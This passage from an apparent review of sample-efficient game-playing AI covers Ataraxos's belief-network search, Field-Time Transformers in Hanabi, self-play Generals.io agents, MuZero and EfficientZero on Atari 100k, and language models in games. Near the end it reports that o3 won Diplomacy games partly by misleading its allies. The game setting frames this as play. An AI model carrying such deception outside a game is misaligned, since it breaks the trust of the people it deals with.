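DeepMind's team left out lookahead search because the opponent's pieces could be arranged in too many ways. Ataraxos has a second neural network, the belief network, that estimates the ranks of the opponent's hidden pieces from how they have moved. Before a move, Ataraxos draws plausible arrangements from this network, plays out its candidate moves in each, and averages the results.

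Sokota and colleagues treat the search as one more small policy update that applies only to the current position, because always choosing the move with the best average would make the program predictable. In a simplified version, suppose the network plays move A 60% of the time and move B 40%, and their average values in the simulations are 0.10 and 0.20. Multiplying each probability by *e* raised to ten times the value, then rescaling, gives 36% for A and 64% for B. The program now prefers B but still plays A often enough to be hard to predict.

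Search makes a policy stronger without further training, so it saves training games only indirectly. The gain varies by game. In two-player Hanabi, Ataraxos's method played a perfect game 70% of the time without search and 78% with it. In five-player Hanabi, it did so 27% of the time without search and 58% with it.

Newer search methods may improve play more. *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) describes a method that keeps training the network during a game, on the situation it faces. This often improved play more than the kind of search used in Ataraxos. The network's original weights have to be restored after each game, because changes that help in one situation can damage the policy elsewhere. *Look-ahead Reasoning with a Learned Model* (2025) describes a search that won up to 80% of head-to-head games against regularised Nash dynamics, even where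 more than 10^18 hidden situations were possible.

Sampling hidden pieces from a belief network works with any number of opponents. But the network is trained on games between copies of the same agent, so its beliefs may be wrong for opponents who play differently. A close-to-equilibrium policy limits the damage from such errors when there is one opponent. It offers no such protection against several opponents, and search can also shift winnings from one opponent to another, as Li and Huang showed for poker.

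Sokota and colleagues tested their method in Barrage Stratego (a shorter version of Stratego), Hanabi and Dou Dizhu, as well as Stratego itself. In Dou Dizhu it beat PerfectDou by about 0.2 points a deal. These games are two-player zero-sum, fully cooperative, or contests between two teams, so none has three independent players.

### Networks that fit the game

A better network design can also reduce how much a program needs to play. In Hanabi, the usual network reads one long list of facts at each turn and compresses the whole history into a single memory. The network in *Field-Time Transformers* (Fan and Farina, 2026) instead keeps a separate record for each lasting component of the game, which in Hanabi means the five colours and the five card numbers. Each layer relates a component first to its own past and then to the other components at the same moment. The network also chooses each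 hint from the record for that colour or number, so what it learns about hinting "red" helps it to hint "blue".

The new network and the older one were each trained with the same learning algorithm for 10.5 billion steps of play, using about the same computation per move. In two-player Hanabi, the new network played perfect games 84.7% of the time, compared with 73.2% for the older one. In three-player Hanabi, the figures were 97.1% and 83.4%. The older network had more than ten times as many weights, so size doesn't explain the gap. After about 790 million steps, the new network had overtaken Ataraxos's two-player Hanabi policy without search.

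These runs also bear on whether extra players make learning harder. Each used the same number of steps:

| Players | Average score out of 25 | Perfect games |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.78 | 84.7% |
| 3 | 24.96 | 97.1% |
| 4 | 24.95 | 95.8% |
| 5 | 24.86 | 88.8% |

In *The Hanabi Challenge*, both learning programs scored much lower with five players than with two. Fan and Farina's best results came with three and four players, so the earlier decline was at least partly due to weaknesses in those programs. However, Hanabi's players share one score, and each agent played with copies of itself. Their design also beat earlier programs at Dou Dizhu, the four-player card game Guan Dan and Dark Chess, which all have two sides.

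The argument for this design does not depend on the number of players. The design does need a person who knows which parts of a game belong together, and in that sense it uses knowledge from outside the game.

### Generals.io with and without human games

Straka and Schmid's two agents for Generals.io help show how useful such knowledge is. In this game, each player starts with one base, called a general, on a map mostly hidden by fog. Players capture land to grow an army and win by capturing the opposing general.

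| | 2025 agent | 2026 agent |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Imitation of 16,320 human games | Random weights |
| Reward | Final result, plus bonuses for land, army and castles | Final result only |
| Opponents in training | A pool of three earlier agents | Its latest version |
| Result in one-on-one ranked play | Among the top 25 | First in all ten weekly standings |

Random moves in Generals.io almost never capture a general, so a program that starts out playing randomly hardly ever wins. *Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning* describes how the 2025 agent got around this. The developer downloaded 347,000 recorded games, threw out those in which players sat idle, and kept games that involved a strong player. Imitating these games was enough to place the network among roughly the top 150 players.

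Self-play then improved the agent, but it always learned the same style of gathering an army and attacking, which good defenders could beat. Bonuses fixed part of this by rewarding each move according to the change in a score that compares the agent's land, army and castles with the opponent's. Such bonuses cancel out over a whole game, except for a starting amount that no later move can affect, so in theory they leave the best policy unchanged. They made the agent much better at expanding, and different weightings of land, army and castles produced visibly different styles of play.

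The 2026 agent solved the beginner's problem without human games by starting training with the two generals only two to six cells apart, where random moves sometimes capture one. The distance increased whenever the agent won at least 60% of its test games against a random player, until it reached the 17 or more cells of the real game.

The agent trained for seven days on four graphics processors, then won 946 of 1,147 ranked games over two months. It beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. It also beat the 2025 agent 22–1, losing the one game because of a connection failure.

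The 2026 agent also had a different network and far more training, so this doesn't show that human games were useless. Straka and Schmid's test of the bonuses is a fairer measure of outside help. With everything else equal, agents trained with bonuses led those trained without them by 150 rating points after 24 hours and by 90 after 48. Human knowledge sped up early learning, but its advantage shrank with more training, much as it did in Go when AlphaGo Zero overtook a network that had learned from experts.

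The 2026 agent's developers also helped it by choosing what the network should remember about hidden parts of the map, such as where it last saw the enemy general.

### What a faster simulator buys

The 2025 simulator ran on CPUs and slowed training. A new simulator plays 684,000 turns a second on a machine where the old one played 8,800. On a single GPU, it plays 42.8 million turns a second.

The developer reports that the 2026 agent trained on 260 billion steps. Self-play games lasted about 730 turns on average, so it played roughly 180 to 360 million games, depending on whether the step count includes both players' moves. The agent therefore needed at least as many games as Ataraxos did for Stratego. A faster simulator reduces the time each game takes, but it doesn't make the program learn more from each game.

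Faster simulation also helps only up to a point. At 42.8 million turns a second, the simulator could produce 260 billion turns in less than two hours, but training took a week. Almost all the time went into choosing moves and updating the network, as it did with the mahjong simulator Mahjax.

Fast simulation is also possible with more than two players. The Generals.io simulator runs four-player free-for-all games at 18.6 million turns a second. The rest of the 2026 method is harder to apply to games with more players. Its developers dropped the pool of past opponents because, in theory, regularised self-play converges in two-player zero-sum games. In a free-for-all, a player who captures a general takes all of the loser's land and half of the army, so two players who exhaust themselves fighting each other may let a third win. It is not known whether an agent that trains only against its latest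 copy would learn to handle this.

### Learning the rules from a few games

AlphaZero's search needs a simulator that returns the next position after any move. MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, learns a replacement from experience. It uses three functions, all of them neural networks:

$$s^0=h(o),\qquad (r^k,s^k)=g(s^{k-1},a^k),\qquad (\mathbf p^k,v^k)=f(s^k)$$

MuZero's function *h* turns the observation *o*, such as the latest screen images, into a list of numbers *s*⁰ that stands for the current situation. The function *g* takes this list and a possible action *a*, and predicts the reward *r* and the next list. The function *f* gives move probabilities **p** and a value *v*, as AlphaZero's network does. By applying *g* repeatedly, the search can look several actions ahead without playing them in the real game. In training, MuZero compares its predicted rewards, values and probabilities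 with what happened and with what its searches recommended, but it doesn't have to predict the screen images.

This saves experience because the program can examine actions it has never tried in a given situation and can keep learning from old games, which policy-gradient methods such as PPO have to throw away. Records of old games still show accurately how the game responds to each action, even though the player was weak. MuZero can search a stored position again with its current network and learn from the improved result. With this change, it used 200 million frames per Atari game instead of 20 billion, and its median score was still about seven times the human level.

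EfficientZero (2021) extended the idea by adding a training signal that makes the predicted next situation match the one that followed, so the model learns from every step of play, even when there is no reward. It also uses the model to correct value estimates from old data, as *Human-Like Goalkeeping in a Realistic Football Simulation* (2025) notes in its survey of the field.

The standard test is Atari 100k, which consists of 26 games and allows 100,000 actions in each, or 1.85 hours of real-time play according to *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025). On a scale where random play is 0% and the human reference is 100%, EfficientZero averaged 194%, with a median of 109%. It trained on one five-hundredth of the 200 million frames that agents such as Double DQN needed.

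### Where the Atari test stands in 2026

Averages above 100% are now common, and recent work often pursues other goals. *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026), for example, reached 110.4% with a single model for all 26 games, whereas most agents use a separate network for each game.

An agent can average above 100% of the human level and still be far below people at some games, because it scores many times the human level at a few others. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026) compares four recent agents. Their best score on Alien was 1,204.5, against 7,128 for the human reference and 184.8 for random play, which is about 15% on the human scale. Their best score on Amidar was about 16% on the same scale.

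The number of frames also leaves out some of the experience behind a result. When Botos and colleagues compared EfficientZero with people, they added three easier warm-up levels to each game, tried many settings for each game separately, and kept the best. They report how much the chosen version played, which doesn't include the play in the discarded runs.

Learning from few games can take a great deal of computation, though it does not always. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) measured training times for two agents on one graphics processor. DreamerV3 took four to four and a half hours per game, while DIAMOND took 145 to 150 hours to learn from less than two hours of play. *Simple, Good, Fast* (2025) describes a method that needs only an hour and a half, though on a faster processor.

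Methods that reduce the number of games needed matter when experience is slow to gather or involves people. They make little sense when a simulator is fast. The Generals.io simulator produces 100,000 turns in about two milliseconds, so using 150 hours of computation to avoid simulating them is not worthwhile.

Atari games have one player. In games with more players, a learned model that predicts what happens next must also predict the opponents' moves. It treats their habits as if they were rules of the game, which works only while they keep playing the same way. Records of past games also go out of date when opponents change how they play, though they still show correctly how the pieces move.

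In Go, MuZero avoids this because its search chooses the moves for both sides, using one value with the sign reversed for the opponent. A version for more players would need a separate value for each player, as in *Multiplayer AlphaZero*. Even with a perfect model of the rules, it could not predict the choice of a kingmaker, a player who cannot win but can decide who does.

### What language models bring to the table

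A general-purpose language model can start playing a game without any practice games. Its training text includes rulebooks, strategy advice and many accounts of how people behave, including how they bluff and betray one another. In this sense, using a language model reduces the game experience needed more than any other approach, though the model requires training on an enormous amount of text.

In games with several independent players, self-play does not give an agent knowledge of human conventions. In Hanabi, a cooperative game, Claude Fable 5.1 needed only a written description of these conventions to produce a program that played well with a partner that follows them. Ordinary self-play agents could not play well with such a partner.

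Results in competitive games are more mixed. At Liar's Poker, o3 and GPT-4.1 lost to Solly in two-player games, partly because they did not bluff. A model can apparently have the information that people bluff without bluffing at the right frequency. Self-play is good at finding that frequency, at least with two players.

In 2025, the media company Every ran an exhibition in which language models without special training played full seven-player games of Diplomacy, including the negotiation. OpenAI's o3 was the most successful, partly because it misled its allies. The games show that a general model can manage the rules, the messages and some deception, but not how it would do against people, because all seven players were language models. Cicero did well against people in 2022, but it had learned from tens of thousands of human games.

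Self-play training quickly improved a language model in the November 2026 experiment on games with a hidden player, but learning from one seat against unchanging opponents worked at least as well. These games resemble Werewolf and have more than two players, but most of the players share a goal, so there are two sides.

The case for using outside knowledge also holds in games with more than two players. An equilibrium policy protects a chess or Stratego player who knows nothing about the opponent, but no policy gives a Diplomacy player that protection, so the player has to know something about the other six. It is still unclear how to combine such knowledge with the exact probabilities that self-play produces.

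The amount of text that language models generate is one obstacle to training them by self-play. In Dewey and colleagues' matches against Solly, GPT-5.4 used about 4,000 tokens to reason about each decision. At that rate, a million hands with five decisions each would take 20 billion tokens, and Solly learned from billions of hands. A language model that trains by self-play therefore has to learn from far fewer games than the programs that beat people at Stratego, poker or Go.
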